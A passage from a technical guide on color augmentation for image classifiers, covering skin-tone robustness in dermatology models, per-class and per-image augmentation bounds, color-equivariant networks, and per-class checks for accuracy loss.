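The first three results differ too little to rank. The lower result in the last row is more convincing and supports the randomized conversion. Augmentation also had an advantage because it requires images from the clinic where the model will be used. Normalization can process each new image separately, but it has to run on every one.

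All four accuracies are less impressive than they look, because 508 of the 607 test images are malignant and a program that always answered "malignant" would be right 83.7% of the time. The images come from *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* (Rezk, Eltorki and El-Dakhakhni, 2022). Accuracy on this set can rise just because a network answers "malignant" more often, so AUC would be a better measure.

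Rezk and colleagues, who developed the earlier method in the table, report both measures. When they added the generated images to the training set, accuracy rose from 56% to 76% and AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.72. The improvement in AUC is worthwhile, but the 20-point gain in accuracy probably exaggerates the benefit.

They also had eight dermatologists diagnose a sample of the generated images, and the diagnoses were correct in 360 of 480 cases. Dermatologists misdiagnose real photographs too, so the recoloring may not have caused all the errors, but other studies could use the same check to test whether the labels still fit the recolored images.

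### Skin tone as unwanted variation

A melanoma is a melanoma on any skin, so it seems reasonable to train a model to ignore skin tone. Pakzad, Abhishek and Hamarneh (2022), in *CIRCLe*, did this with about 16,500 photographs of 114 skin conditions. Their labels use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1, the lightest skin, to type 6, the darkest. One network redraws each photograph with a different skin type, and the classifier's training objective penalizes differences between its features for the two versions:

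$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \lVert r - r' \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $r$ and $r'$ are the features of the original and the redrawn photograph, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives accuracy with and without the penalty for two kinds of network.

| Skin type | VGG-16, without | VGG-16, with | DenseNet-121, without | DenseNet-121, with |
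|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 37.9% | 39.3% | 41.3% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 42.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 52.8% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 59.2% | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| 5 | 60.4% | 61.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 50.7% | 51.2% | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| All | 47.1% | 48.8% | 45.1% | 46.2% |

With VGG-16, every group gained a little, but the darkest gained the least. With DenseNet-121, accuracy on type 6 fell by 4.8 points, but that is only about six test photographs and may be chance. The fairness score that Pakzad and colleagues use still improved for this network, because it depends on the most accurate group, the least accurate group and the average. A group in between can lose accuracy without making the score worse, so papers also need to report each group's accuracy.

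VGG-16 was least accurate on the lightest skin, even though the dataset contains far more light skin than dark. Yang, Rezk and colleagues cite a study that found gaps of 10% to 30% between light and dark skin. The gap evidently depends on the dataset, and perhaps on which diseases each group's photographs show. The dataset's labels are also unreliable. People without dermatological training assigned the skin types, and Pakzad and colleagues found many wrongly labeled photographs.

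The invariance penalty did little to make up for missing photographs. When training included only skin types 1 and 2, accuracy on type 6 was 11.3% without the penalty and 11.5% with it.

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) changes only the skin around the lesion. It estimates where the lesion is from maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier, then repaints everything else with textured skin in tones from type 1 to type 6. This amounts to a wide color bound for the surroundings and a bound of zero for the lesion, which keeps its original colors.

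To test the effect, they put 150 lesions on six skin tones. The ordinary network changed its answer in 19.8% of cases, compared with 5.4% for the network trained on repainted images. On 342 unaltered images, the ordinary network was 84.8% accurate and the other 83.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random backgrounds that did not imitate skin tones worked about as well, so varying the surroundings seems to matter more than matching real tones.

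The benefit was much smaller on 100 real photographs of dark skin, where accuracy rose from 64% to 66%. A network trained on all the original images, without repainting or class balancing, got 82% of them right, although it was less accurate on the main test set. Repainting had made the model steadier when the background changed, but not much better at diagnosing lesions on dark skin.

In an earlier version of the method, Attia and Mukherjee also tried color and brightness jitter inside the lesion. Accuracy on unaltered images was 79.8% with this jitter alone and 82.7% with repainting alone. Combining them did not improve accuracy on unaltered images and lowered it on repainted ones from 81.0% to 79.2%. Each result comes from one run, and the standard error is about 2 points, so this is only weak evidence against recoloring the lesion.

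### Redness on darker skin

Ignoring skin tone is riskier for inflammation than for melanoma, because the same inflammatory disease has different colors on different skin. *Psoriasis in skin of color* (2026) describes plaques that are red or salmon-colored on light skin but often violet, dark brown or grayish on dark skin, where melanin, the skin's brown pigment, masks the redness.

A single color shift applied to the whole image cannot turn an accurate picture of psoriasis on light skin into an accurate picture of it on dark skin. If an engineer darkens a photograph until the healthy skin is brown, the red plaque becomes dark red, but on a real patient with brown skin it might be violet or gray. The plaque would need a different shift from the skin around it, and the right shift could differ between diseases.

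Doctors use skin tone as context when they judge redness. *Considerations for Physicians Treating Skin of Color* (2024) reports that clinicians often underestimate the severity of eczema on darker skin, and that some experts suggest adding one point to the redness score for these patients. *Art of prevention* (2022) recommends also looking closely at the unaffected skin. A model that cannot distinguish skin tones cannot make this correction, and one trained on images with the area around the rash recolored may learn to ignore the skin it should compare with the rash.

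Attia and Mukherjee expect their method to transfer to other conditions whose appearance changes with pigmentation. That seems doubtful for rashes. Repainting the surrounding skin changes how red the rash is relative to it, and a rash that keeps its light-skin color on dark skin may not look like any real patient's rash.

Color meters do not fully solve the problem either. Aoki and colleagues measured higher redness in patients with darker skin and suggested that the meter can detect inflammation the eye misses. But the readings also rose with melanin on unaffected skin, so the meter may count some pigment as redness. Only one of the 44 patients had type 6 skin, too few to set a bound for that group.

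For inflammatory conditions, it is therefore safer to limit color augmentation to plausible lighting changes across the whole image, keep healthy skin in view, and collect real photographs of each condition on each skin tone. Accuracy must then be checked for each combination of condition and skin tone, which requires reliable tone labels.

Estimating skin tone from the photograph can fail. Attia and Mukherjee tried a common formula based on lightness and yellowness, but it often classified images as dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself. Inflammation can also distort the result. In measurements by Aoki and colleagues, the same patients' average result was "intermediate" on the arm but "brown", two categories darker, on the rash.

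## Methods for tasks where no single bound works

A single color bound fails when some images, such as those of cars, need a wide bound and others, such as those of signal lamps, need a narrow one. It also fails when changes in lighting exceed half the color difference between classes, as with images of fruit or skin. In these cases, an engineer can give classes or images their own bounds, add recolored images with corrected labels to the training data, or use a network that keeps color information while sharing what it learns across colors.

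### Separate bounds for classes

The simplest change is to give each class its own bound. In the earlier example, a ripe tomato has a hue of 20 degrees, an unripe one has a hue of 80, and people call a tomato ripe up to 65. A single bound has to stay below 15 degrees, but with its own bound the ripe tomato could shift by almost 45.

Separate bounds of 40 degrees for the ripe tomato and 12 degrees for the unripe one would be safe. The tomatoes are 60 degrees apart and the bounds add up to 52, so the ranges do not overlap. When bounds differ between classes, their sum must be less than the distance between the classes. The half-gap condition is the special case in which both bounds are equal.

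Class bounds could lead a network to treat unnatural background colors as a clue to the class. If car pictures appear in training with every hue and lamp pictures only with natural ones, the network may learn to associate purple grass with cars. This should matter little on ordinary photographs, but it could bias the network under strongly colored light. Recoloring only the car, not the background, would remove the clue.

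### Bounds for single images

Researchers have mostly tested varying bounds image by image, and for small pixel changes instead of color. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, start from the observation that some CIFAR-10 birds are within 8 pixel steps of a picture that looks like a deer, while other pictures keep their class under much larger changes. Their program finds a bound for each training image as follows:

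1. For the first few passes through the data, it trains with the same bound for every image.
2. It then attacks each image within a slightly larger bound than before. If the network still gives the right answer, the bound grows.
3. If the network fails at the larger bound but withstands the current one, the bound stays the same. If it fails at both, the bound shrinks.
4. The program averages the new bound with the old one, so that it changes gradually, and trains on the image attacked within it. Images that the network gets wrong even without an attack stay unaltered.

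The table compares this with ordinary adversarial training. The attacks on CIFAR pictures could change each pixel value by 8 steps out of 255.

| Benchmark and network | Clean, one bound | Clean, bound per image | Attacked, one bound | Attacked, bound per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
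| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4 steps | 51.0% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 16 steps | 51.0% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 22.7% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by more than 4 points and robustness hardly changed. Balaji and colleagues also trained networks with fixed bounds from 1 to 8 steps, and none combined clean and robust accuracy as well. The ImageNet result is less convincing. The network with individual bounds was 13 points less accurate under the largest attack, and it was compared only with a network whose fixed bound was 16 steps. A smaller fixed bound might have given much of the same gain in clean accuracy.

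*CAT* (2020), short for customized adversarial training, changes the training label as well as the bound. It softens the label according to how much the image is changed, as *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, so the target might be 80% "bird" instead of 100%. This suits ripeness, since an orange tomato could count as partly ripe. Ordinary label softening spreads the remainder over all the classes, but for ripeness it would make more sense to assign the remainder to the neighboring stage. The published test of *CAT* used pixel attacks on CIFAR-10.

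Later work raises objections to individual bounds. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) criticizes *CAT* and a related method, MMA, for training on examples that only just cross the network's decision boundary, which may leave the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA was no more robust than standard adversarial training against AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks. Searching for bounds also takes a lot of computation, as the program by Balaji and colleagues runs one or two extra attacks per image in each pass.

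A more basic problem for color is that the program widens a bound whenever the network's answer stays the same, without checking whether that answer is still correct. If a network has learned to ignore hue, no hue shift changes its answer for a red lamp, and the bound grows until it includes green. If the network relies on color unnecessarily, as GoogLeNet did for lifeboats, the bound stays narrow even though a wide one would be safe. The method could therefore reinforce whatever the network learned first. Anyone using it for color should cap each bound at the label-changing distance measured for that class.

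### Measuring how far a change points toward another class

Muthukumar, Pal, Sulam and Vidal avoid this problem in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, because their measure depends on labeled training images, not on a network's predictions. They start with a picture of a rose hip and change it in several ways, all equal in size as measured by the largest change to any pixel value. Noise, blur and a change of saturation leave it a rose hip, but another change of the same size leads to a different class. A useful measure should therefore account for the direction of a change.

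They store 50 representative training images for each class. For a picture $x$ and a change $\delta$, the measure is

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle,\, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{x}-x \rVert}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\lVert \tilde{x}-x \rVert}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ ranges over the stored images of all other classes, $u$ is the direction from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, and $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is the distance the change covers in that direction. A change that turns $x$ into one of these stored images scores at least 2. A score of at most 1 means that the altered image is at least as close to $x$ as to any stored image of another class. Requiring such a score is therefore a half-gap condition with a separate limit in each direction.

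Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on ImageNet with 30 kinds of corruption at five strengths. These included changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, but not hue. With a suitable threshold, the measure accepted most corruptions and rejected differences between pictures of different classes, which no threshold on the largest pixel change could do. However, it also gave high scores to some strong weather effects and some strong changes in the group that includes brightness, contrast and saturation, although these do not change the label.

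The measure would probably miss small colored objects. Suppose a signal lamp fills 1% of a street photograph and changes from pure red to pure green. Suppose also that the stored photographs of green signals show other streets, with pixel values that typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change then scores about 0.14, far below 1, even though it reverses the signal's meaning. The same change could score 2 on a tight crop of the lamp. The measure can be limited to certain regions of a picture, so marking the lamp would help, but nobody appears to have tried this for hue.

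### Recoloring that changes the label

Instead of avoiding recolorings that change the class, a training program can use them and correct the label. TigAug, the traffic-light tool by Lu and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. It cuts each red or green signal out of the photograph and fills the hole to match the surroundings.
2. It changes the hue, so that red becomes green and green becomes red. Yellow signals stay as they are.
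3. It turns the signal upside down, which puts the lit lamp in the right position for its new color.
4. It updates the label. For arrows, "stop left" becomes "go left".
5. It blends the signal back into the photograph.

The tool changes all the red and green signals in a photograph together, so two signals for the same lane still agree.

Such pairs can teach a network that color matters. Suppose two pictures of a round lamp differ only in color, and their labels are "red" and "green". A network that ignores hue gives both pictures the same probability $p$ of being red. Its average loss on the pair is

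$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln p + \ln(1-p)\right]$$

The loss for a network that ignores hue is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.69, the same as guessing. A network that uses hue can bring the loss close to zero, so training encourages the network to use it. Ordinary jitter over all hues discourages this, because it produces images of a green lamp labeled "red".

Turning the signal upside down makes the picture realistic and is right for testing a detector, but it makes the picture less useful for teaching a network to use color. The lit lamp changes position along with its color, so the network could learn the new label from position alone. Adding close crops of single lamps would help, because they don't show where the lamp sits in the signal.

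Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on two sets of street photographs. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds each signal, outlines it accurately and names its state correctly. They altered the test pictures with the color swap and eleven other changes, including rain, blur and rotated signals. The changes lowered the score by 39.8% on average, and every kind of change, including the color swap, lowered it by at least 17.1%.

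They then retrained on the original pictures plus a fifth of the altered training pictures for each change. Scores on altered pictures rose by 67.5% on average, and scores on the original pictures stayed about the same. Before retraining, the YOLOv5 detector scored 0.615 on the original pictures of the larger dataset and 0.422 on the altered ones. After training on all twelve changes together, it scored 0.608 on the altered pictures.

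These averages combine very different changes, so the benefit of the color swap alone is uncertain. Some of the drop may also come from visible signs of editing rather than confusion about color. Graduate students judged between 32% and 56% of the color-swapped pictures unnatural. Removing those pictures from the training data made little difference to the retrained detectors, which is reassuring because the checking took two person-months. The color swap was the slowest change, at about 3 seconds per picture.

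The method works for lamps because a red lamp recolored to match the hue of local green signals looks like a green lamp. It should also work for the colored balls in the robot experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, where a program could swap the balls' colors and change which one is correct. It is riskier for fruit because ripening changes more than hue, so someone who knows the stages of ripening should check the recolored pictures. For skin, painting a blue-gray patch on a picture of a harmless mole may not produce a realistic melanoma.

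### Color equivariant convolution

A network may be trained on hundreds of red flowers of a certain shape and only a few blue ones. Its filters, small grids of weights that respond to matching patterns in the image, then detect red petals better than blue ones. The color equivariant convolution of Lengyel and colleagues applies every filter in several hues, so the network shares what it learns about shape across colors.

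Each color is a point in a space with red, green and blue axes, and a hue shift is a rotation around the line of grays. The network makes three copies of each filter in its first layer, with the weights rotated by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Take a filter that covers one pixel and has weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for red, green and blue. Rotating it by 120 degrees moves the 1 to green, and another 120 degrees moves it to blue. The three copies respond to signal lamps as follows:

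| Lamp (red, green, blue values) | Red copy | Green copy | Blue copy | Largest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.70 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.70 |
| Green (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | −0.35 | 0.70 | −0.35 | 0.70 |
| Amber (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.60 | 0.45 |

The red and green lamps produce the same three numbers in different places. This holds for any filter, because a rotation does not change how well two colors match if it applies to both. If $H$ is the rotation by 120 degrees, $f$ the color in the picture and $\psi$ the filter's weights, then

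$$(Hf)\cdot(H^k\psi) = f\cdot(H^{k-1}\psi)$$

A shift of the picture's hue by 120 degrees therefore moves each response from one copy to the next.

The network stores the three responses along an added hue dimension, and the filters in later layers span all three positions. A later filter might detect a red center with a green surround, and its copies would detect green within blue and blue within red. All three filters share weights, so each training picture improves all of them.

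Pooling over the hue dimension, for example by keeping only the largest response, turns equivariance into invariance. The red and green lamps are identical in the last column of the table. The amber lamp still differs because pooling over three copies removes only shifts of 120 and 240 degrees. Three copies are a poor choice for traffic signals because red and green are roughly 120 degrees apart.

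The networks that Lengyel and colleagues tested on photographs pool over hue at the end, so they give the same answer if the whole picture shifts by 120 degrees. They can still use relations between colors inside the picture, such as a yellow center in a purple flower. When the researchers removed the pooling, the network became about as sensitive to hue shifts as an ordinary one. They also left it out when their networks had to name the color of a digit, and leaving it out makes sense for separating red lamps from green ones too.

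### Results on flowers and ImageNet

The table gives results for Flowers-102. "First two stages" means that only the first two of the network's four stages are equivariant, with pooling after them. The hue-shifted rows are averages over all angles.

| Training and test | Ordinary | All stages equivariant | First two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jitter, original pictures | 66.8% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
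| No jitter, hue-shifted | 13.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Jitter, original pictures | 68.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| Jitter, hue-shifted | 68.4% | 73.9% | 71.4% |

On the original flowers, equivariance added 1.4 points without jitter and 5.4 points when both networks trained with jitter. Without jitter, the equivariant network's accuracy peaks at hue shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees and falls in between. Jitter raises accuracy between these peaks. A hue setting of 0.1 helped, and settings above 0.2 made no further difference.

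The best equivariant network barely responds to hue shifts of the whole picture, so its advantage cannot come from associating a species with a particular hue, such as purple. It may come from relations between colors, or from better use of the ten training pictures per species. The equivariant network was even more accurate, at 78.1%, with AugMix instead of jitter.

On ImageNet, the fully equivariant network was less accurate than the ordinary one, by 2.9 points without jitter (66.9% against 69.7%) and 3.8 points with it. This is probably partly because each equivariant layer needs more weights, so Lengyel and colleagues narrowed the network from 64 to 55 channels to keep the total about equal. When only the first one or two stages were equivariant, accuracy was about 70.0%, slightly above the ordinary network, and accuracy on hue-shifted pictures rose from 54.7% to more than 62%.

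Equivariance also increases computation. A fully equivariant ResNet-18 needs 10.3 billion multiplications per image, compared with 7.4 billion for a version with two equivariant stages and 3.6 billion for the ordinary version.

### Avoiding invalid colors

As in hue sweeps, rotating colors can produce invalid values unless the angle is a multiple of 120 degrees. For example, rotating pure red by 60 degrees gives red, green and blue values of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33, and software replaces the negative value with 0. Rotating back then gives 0.89, 0.22 and 0.22, a duller red than the original. Rotating the filters does not include this replacement step, so with four or more hues the filters no longer match hue-shifted pictures exactly.

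Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette solve this by shifting the colors of the image instead of the filter. Their network copies the input several times in hue-saturation-lightness space, shifts the hue of each copy by a different angle, and applies the same filters to every copy. A 60-degree shift turns pure red into pure yellow, and the reverse shift restores pure red. With four hues, this reduced the mismatch between expected and actual features by a factor of more than a thousand.

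The effect on accuracy was smaller. Both equivariant networks in the table use four hues.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Rotated filters | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 68.5% | 66.3% | 72.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 74.6% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| Caltech-101 | 67.3% | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| STL-10 | 81.4% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.0% | 64.5% | 65.3% |

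Shifting the pictures was better than rotating the filters on all six datasets, but the ordinary network was the most accurate on three. On ImageNet, a single run with three hues gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an ordinary network, so large equivariant networks do not have to lose accuracy. This run did not test the correction, however, because three hues produce no invalid colors.

The method also extends to saturation. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, a network with three saturation levels made errors on 16.1% of images, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary network. Using rotated filters to make the network equivariant to hue did not help (28.8%), so the color dimension has to match the one that varies in the images.

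These networks pool at the end too, but the features before pooling still contain the color. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette used those features to sort the cars in CIFAR-10 by hue. A classifier for color-defined classes could use the same features.

### Separate feature spaces

Another way to keep color is to learn several feature spaces, only some of which ignore it. The self-supervised method by Xiao and colleagues does this with several altered copies of each picture. One copy shares the reference copy's recoloring but not its rotation, and another shares its rotation but not its recoloring. In the color-sensitive space, the network has to match the reference only with the copy that shares its recoloring and keep the other copies apart, which requires information about color. Another space ignores all the changes.

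A classifier trained later can use all the spaces together and rely on different features for different classes, so no one has to decide in advance which classes need color. In one example, the classifier relied on color-sensitive features for a species of dragonfly and on features sensitive to rotation and texture for birds.

The extra spaces also make the network larger, so Xiao and colleagues trained a control network with several spaces that were all invariant to every change. They trained all three networks in the table with changes of color, rotation and texture.

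| Features | iNaturalist | Flowers-102 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One space | 39.5% | 81.1% | 77.9% |
| Several spaces, all invariant | 43.4% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Separate spaces | 45.9% | 81.9% | 82.2% |

On iNaturalist, using separate spaces instead of a single one gained 6.4 points, but 3.9 of these came from just having several spaces. The other 2.5 came from keeping the information about color, rotation and texture, so color accounts for only part of that 2.5.

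### Invariance at different depths

Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, vary invariance with network depth. They divide a ResNet into four stages and give each its own training goal. The first stage learns to ignore cropping and one other change, and each later stage learns to ignore one more.

Accuracy was lower when only the last stage had to ignore color, although one might expect that arrangement to preserve color best. With color jitter from the first stage on, accuracy was 33.9% on the CUB birds and 67.1% on 100 ImageNet classes. With jitter only in the last stage, it was 32.9% and 64.5%. The order of the other changes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of color, but it gives no support for postponing color invariance.

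A second part of the method preserves color more directly. During self-supervised training, a small network called the projection head processes the features before the program compares two copies. Zhang and Ma also give the head the amounts by which jitter changed each copy's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The head can then account for the recoloring, so training is less likely to make the main network discard color. They remove the head after training.

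To check this, they trained a classifier to use the features to sort pairs of copies into ten categories by how differently jitter had changed the two. It was right 65.3% of the time with the extra input and 25.0% without it, compared with 10% for guessing. On birds, the extra input raised accuracy from 31.9% to 33.9%. Supplying the position and size of the crop instead raised it to 32.9%, so some of the gain may not be specific to color.

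With both parts and a larger network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 42.2% on birds, from 89.9% to 92.3% on flowers and from 32.1% to 38.1% on iNaturalist. It rose by only 1.4 points on cars and 0.2 on ImageNet. This pattern fits the idea that species recognition benefits most from color. Training needs eight altered copies of each picture instead of two, but the trained network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

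### Joining the features of two networks

Zini and colleagues use the most direct method, which is to train two networks. One is trained with default color jitter and learns mostly shape and texture, and the other is trained with Planckian Jitter and keeps more color. They concatenate the two networks' features and train one linear classifier on the result.

Two networks usually do better than one even if they learn the same things, so as a control the researchers also joined two networks that both used default jitter and differed only in their random starting values.

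| Test, 224 pixels | One network, default jitter | Two networks, default jitter | Default and Planckian Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 54.5% | 56.2% | 60.7% |
| Produce | 67.6% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Textures | 71.4% | 73.5% | 80.5% |
| Flowers | 93.2% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

Joining the two different networks raised accuracy by 6.2 points on birds, of which the control accounts for 1.6, and by 7.1 points on produce, of which the control accounts for 3.0. More than half of each gain therefore seems to come from combining different kinds of features. A control with two Planckian Jitter networks would have made the evidence stronger, especially for textures, where a single such network already reached 77.4%.

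Joining features from a network trained with default jitter and one trained with jitter that leaves out grayscale conversion was less reliable. It reached 78.3% on textures but only 53.1% on birds, below the single network. The joined features with Planckian Jitter were also the most accurate under every simulated light Zini and colleagues tried. Joining features requires training and running two networks, which learn some of the same things.

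### Choosing a method

The right choice depends mainly on why a single bound fails:

| Task | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Many classes come in any color and a few depend on it, such as cars and signal lamps | A bound for each class, based on measured label-changing distances |
| Recoloring an object produces a correct example of another class, as with signal lamps | Recolored pairs with corrected labels, plus narrow jitter with the original label |
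| Some colors are rare in the training data, but shapes are the same across colors | Color equivariant layers, without pooling over hue if color defines the class |
| One pretrained network has to serve many tasks | Separate feature spaces, or jitter amounts as an input to the projection head |
| Accuracy matters more than computing cost | Joined features from one network trained with default jitter and one with Planckian Jitter |

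Bounds for single images are harder to recommend for color until someone tests them on hue.

These methods may not be enough for a tight crop of a banana or a rash under unknown light. In that case, controlled lighting or a reference card would help more than a different training method.

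## Checking that the trained model still uses color

A model trained with any of these methods may still ignore color, even if its robust accuracy is high. Four checks on the trained model can reveal this: accuracy for each class, confusion between classes that differ in color, accuracy under real changes of light or camera, and a paired recoloring test. The first two need only a labeled test set and a second model for comparison, so it makes sense to start with them.

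### How robust accuracy can favor the worse model

Robust accuracy uses the original labels even when the allowed color change is large enough to change an image's true class. It then counts some wrong answers as correct and some correct answers as wrong.

Suppose a test set contains close-ups of 50 red and 50 green signal lamps, and the bound allows recoloring to any hue. One model always names the lamp's color correctly. The worst recoloring turns each red lamp green and each green lamp red. The model then names the new colors, which don't match the original labels, so all 100 answers count as errors and its robust accuracy is 0%. Another model answers "red" every time. Recoloring doesn't change its answers, so it still gets 50 right and its robust accuracy is 50%. A team that looked only at robust accuracy would therefore choose the second model, even though it ignores its input.

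A simple safeguard is to have people label a sample of the recolored images from the worst-case search without seeing the original labels. If they often choose a different label, the bound is too wide. If they choose the original label for all 200 images in a sample, the true share of changed labels is probably below 1.5%.

### Accuracy for each class

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class. For color, the second model should be trained the same way except without changes to hue or saturation.

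Average accuracy can hide losses in individual classes, as research on random cropping shows. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ImageNet networks with tighter and tighter crops for *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%. A statistical test at 99% confidence rejected the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy for 2.6% of the 1,000 classes, compared with at most about 1% expected by chance. The share was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so it is best to test the network that will be used.

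The harm can also affect classes that were not in the original training data. Balestriero and colleagues trained a classifier for the species in iNaturalist on the frozen features of their ImageNet networks. Cropping during ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. Anyone who downloads a pretrained network therefore has to run this check on their own classes.

Some apparent accuracy losses come from the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the cropping experiment and also scored it with labels that allow several correct answers per image. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 with the original labels to 37 with the new ones, and accuracy on barn spiders was then highest under the strongest cropping. The misclassified images are worth checking before the training is changed, especially for ripeness stages, where two neighboring labels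 can both be reasonable.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested augmentations that change color. Stronger RandAugment, which combines color changes with shifts and distortions, raised average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a minority of classes. If that minority was 50 classes, their loss lowered the average by only 0.2 points. Some of the 4-point drop may be chance, because selecting the classes with the largest losses favors those whose measured loss was inflated by noise.

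Color jitter, applied with a probability of one half and with brightness, contrast, saturation and hue all set to 0.1, raised average accuracy by 0.1 points. Most classes gained accuracy, but a significant number lost it, and the network confused some pairs of classes more often. With both RandAugment and jitter, the affected pairs often differed in color or texture, as one would expect if the network had come to use color less.

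Balestriero and colleagues tried to measure how much jitter each class tolerates. They gave jittered images to six pretrained networks and found that accuracy held up for some classes and dropped quickly for others, with similar results across the networks. They interpret a drop as a loss of label information. But as with the hue sweeps, a drop may only show that the networks rely on color, so people still have to judge whether the label changed.

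### Confusion between red, yellow and green lights

Per-class accuracy shows which class lost, but not which class gained its images. For that, Kirichenko and colleagues use the confusion rate

$$CR_{k\to l} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ that the model labels } l}{\text{number of images of class } k}$$

In an invented test set of 10,000 images, 600 show traffic lights and 9,400 show other objects. The table shows the model's answers for the traffic lights before and after training with an overly wide hue bound. Recall is another name for per-class accuracy.

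| Correct label | Answer "red" | Answer "yellow" | Answer "green" | Other answer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (300 images) | 288 → 291 | 6 → 1 | 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 96% → 97% |
| Yellow (60 images) | 4 → 41 | 54 → 12 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 1 | 90% → 20% |
| Green (240 images) | 2 → 5 | 2 → 1 | 232 → 230 | 4 → 4 | 97% → 96% |

Suppose the model also gets slightly better at the other objects, from 8,460 correct answers to 8,490. Accuracy over all 10,000 images then falls from 90.3% to 90.2%, which looks like noise. Even though the model now misses four out of five yellow lights, average accuracy over the 600 lights falls by only 7 points, because few of them are yellow.

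Looking at the wrong statistic can also hide the problem. When the model labels a light "yellow", it is right 86% of the time, compared with 87% before, and recall for red improves. But the confusion rate from yellow to red rises from 7% to 68%, and the number of false positives for red (images of other classes that the model labels red) rises from 6 to 46.

Yellow is the most likely of the three to lose accuracy because it lies between the other two in hue and has the fewest images. When recolored red and yellow lamps look the same, a model makes fewer training errors by labeling them all red, the more common class. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern with cropping. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training images than the rest, 21% were among the most affected classes, at least twice the share expected if class size made no difference.

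### How many test images each class needs

With 60 yellow lights, a fall of 70 points is obvious, but a fall of five points is only three images. If the two models see different test images, the number needed per class is about

$$n = \frac{6.2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies before and after. The factor 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

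| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 340 |
| 90% | 85% | 540 |
| 80% | 75% | 860 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,210 |

Testing both models on the same images reduces these numbers, because only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If $q$ is the share of such images, the formula becomes roughly

$$n = \frac{6.2\,q}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a five-point fall takes about 250 images per class when $q$ is 10%, and about 500 when $q$ is 20%. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, which at a $q$ of 15% is enough to detect only falls of about 14 points or more.

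Checking many classes also produces false alarms, and keeping the chance of any false alarm at about 5% across 20 classes roughly doubles the number of images needed. It takes less work to decide before training which pairs of classes depend on color and to collect enough images for those.

The formulas assume that the images are independent. Two hundred video frames of one signal are closer to one independent image than to 200, so it is better to count signals, fruits or patients than images. The formulas also compare only two particular trained models, so judging the training method takes repeated training runs.

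### Real changes of light and camera

The third check uses photographs taken with the cameras and under the lights that will be used in deployment. The team can use any of the repeated photographs that helped set the bound, as long as it kept them out of training. It has to measure accuracy separately for each class under each light, because a model may have high average accuracy in evening light if cars are easy to classify, yet label half of the unripe fruit as ripe.

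*ImageNet-X*, a set of annotations that group ImageNet pictures by factors such as pose, background and texture, comes with a convenient measure for this:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy under one condition}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

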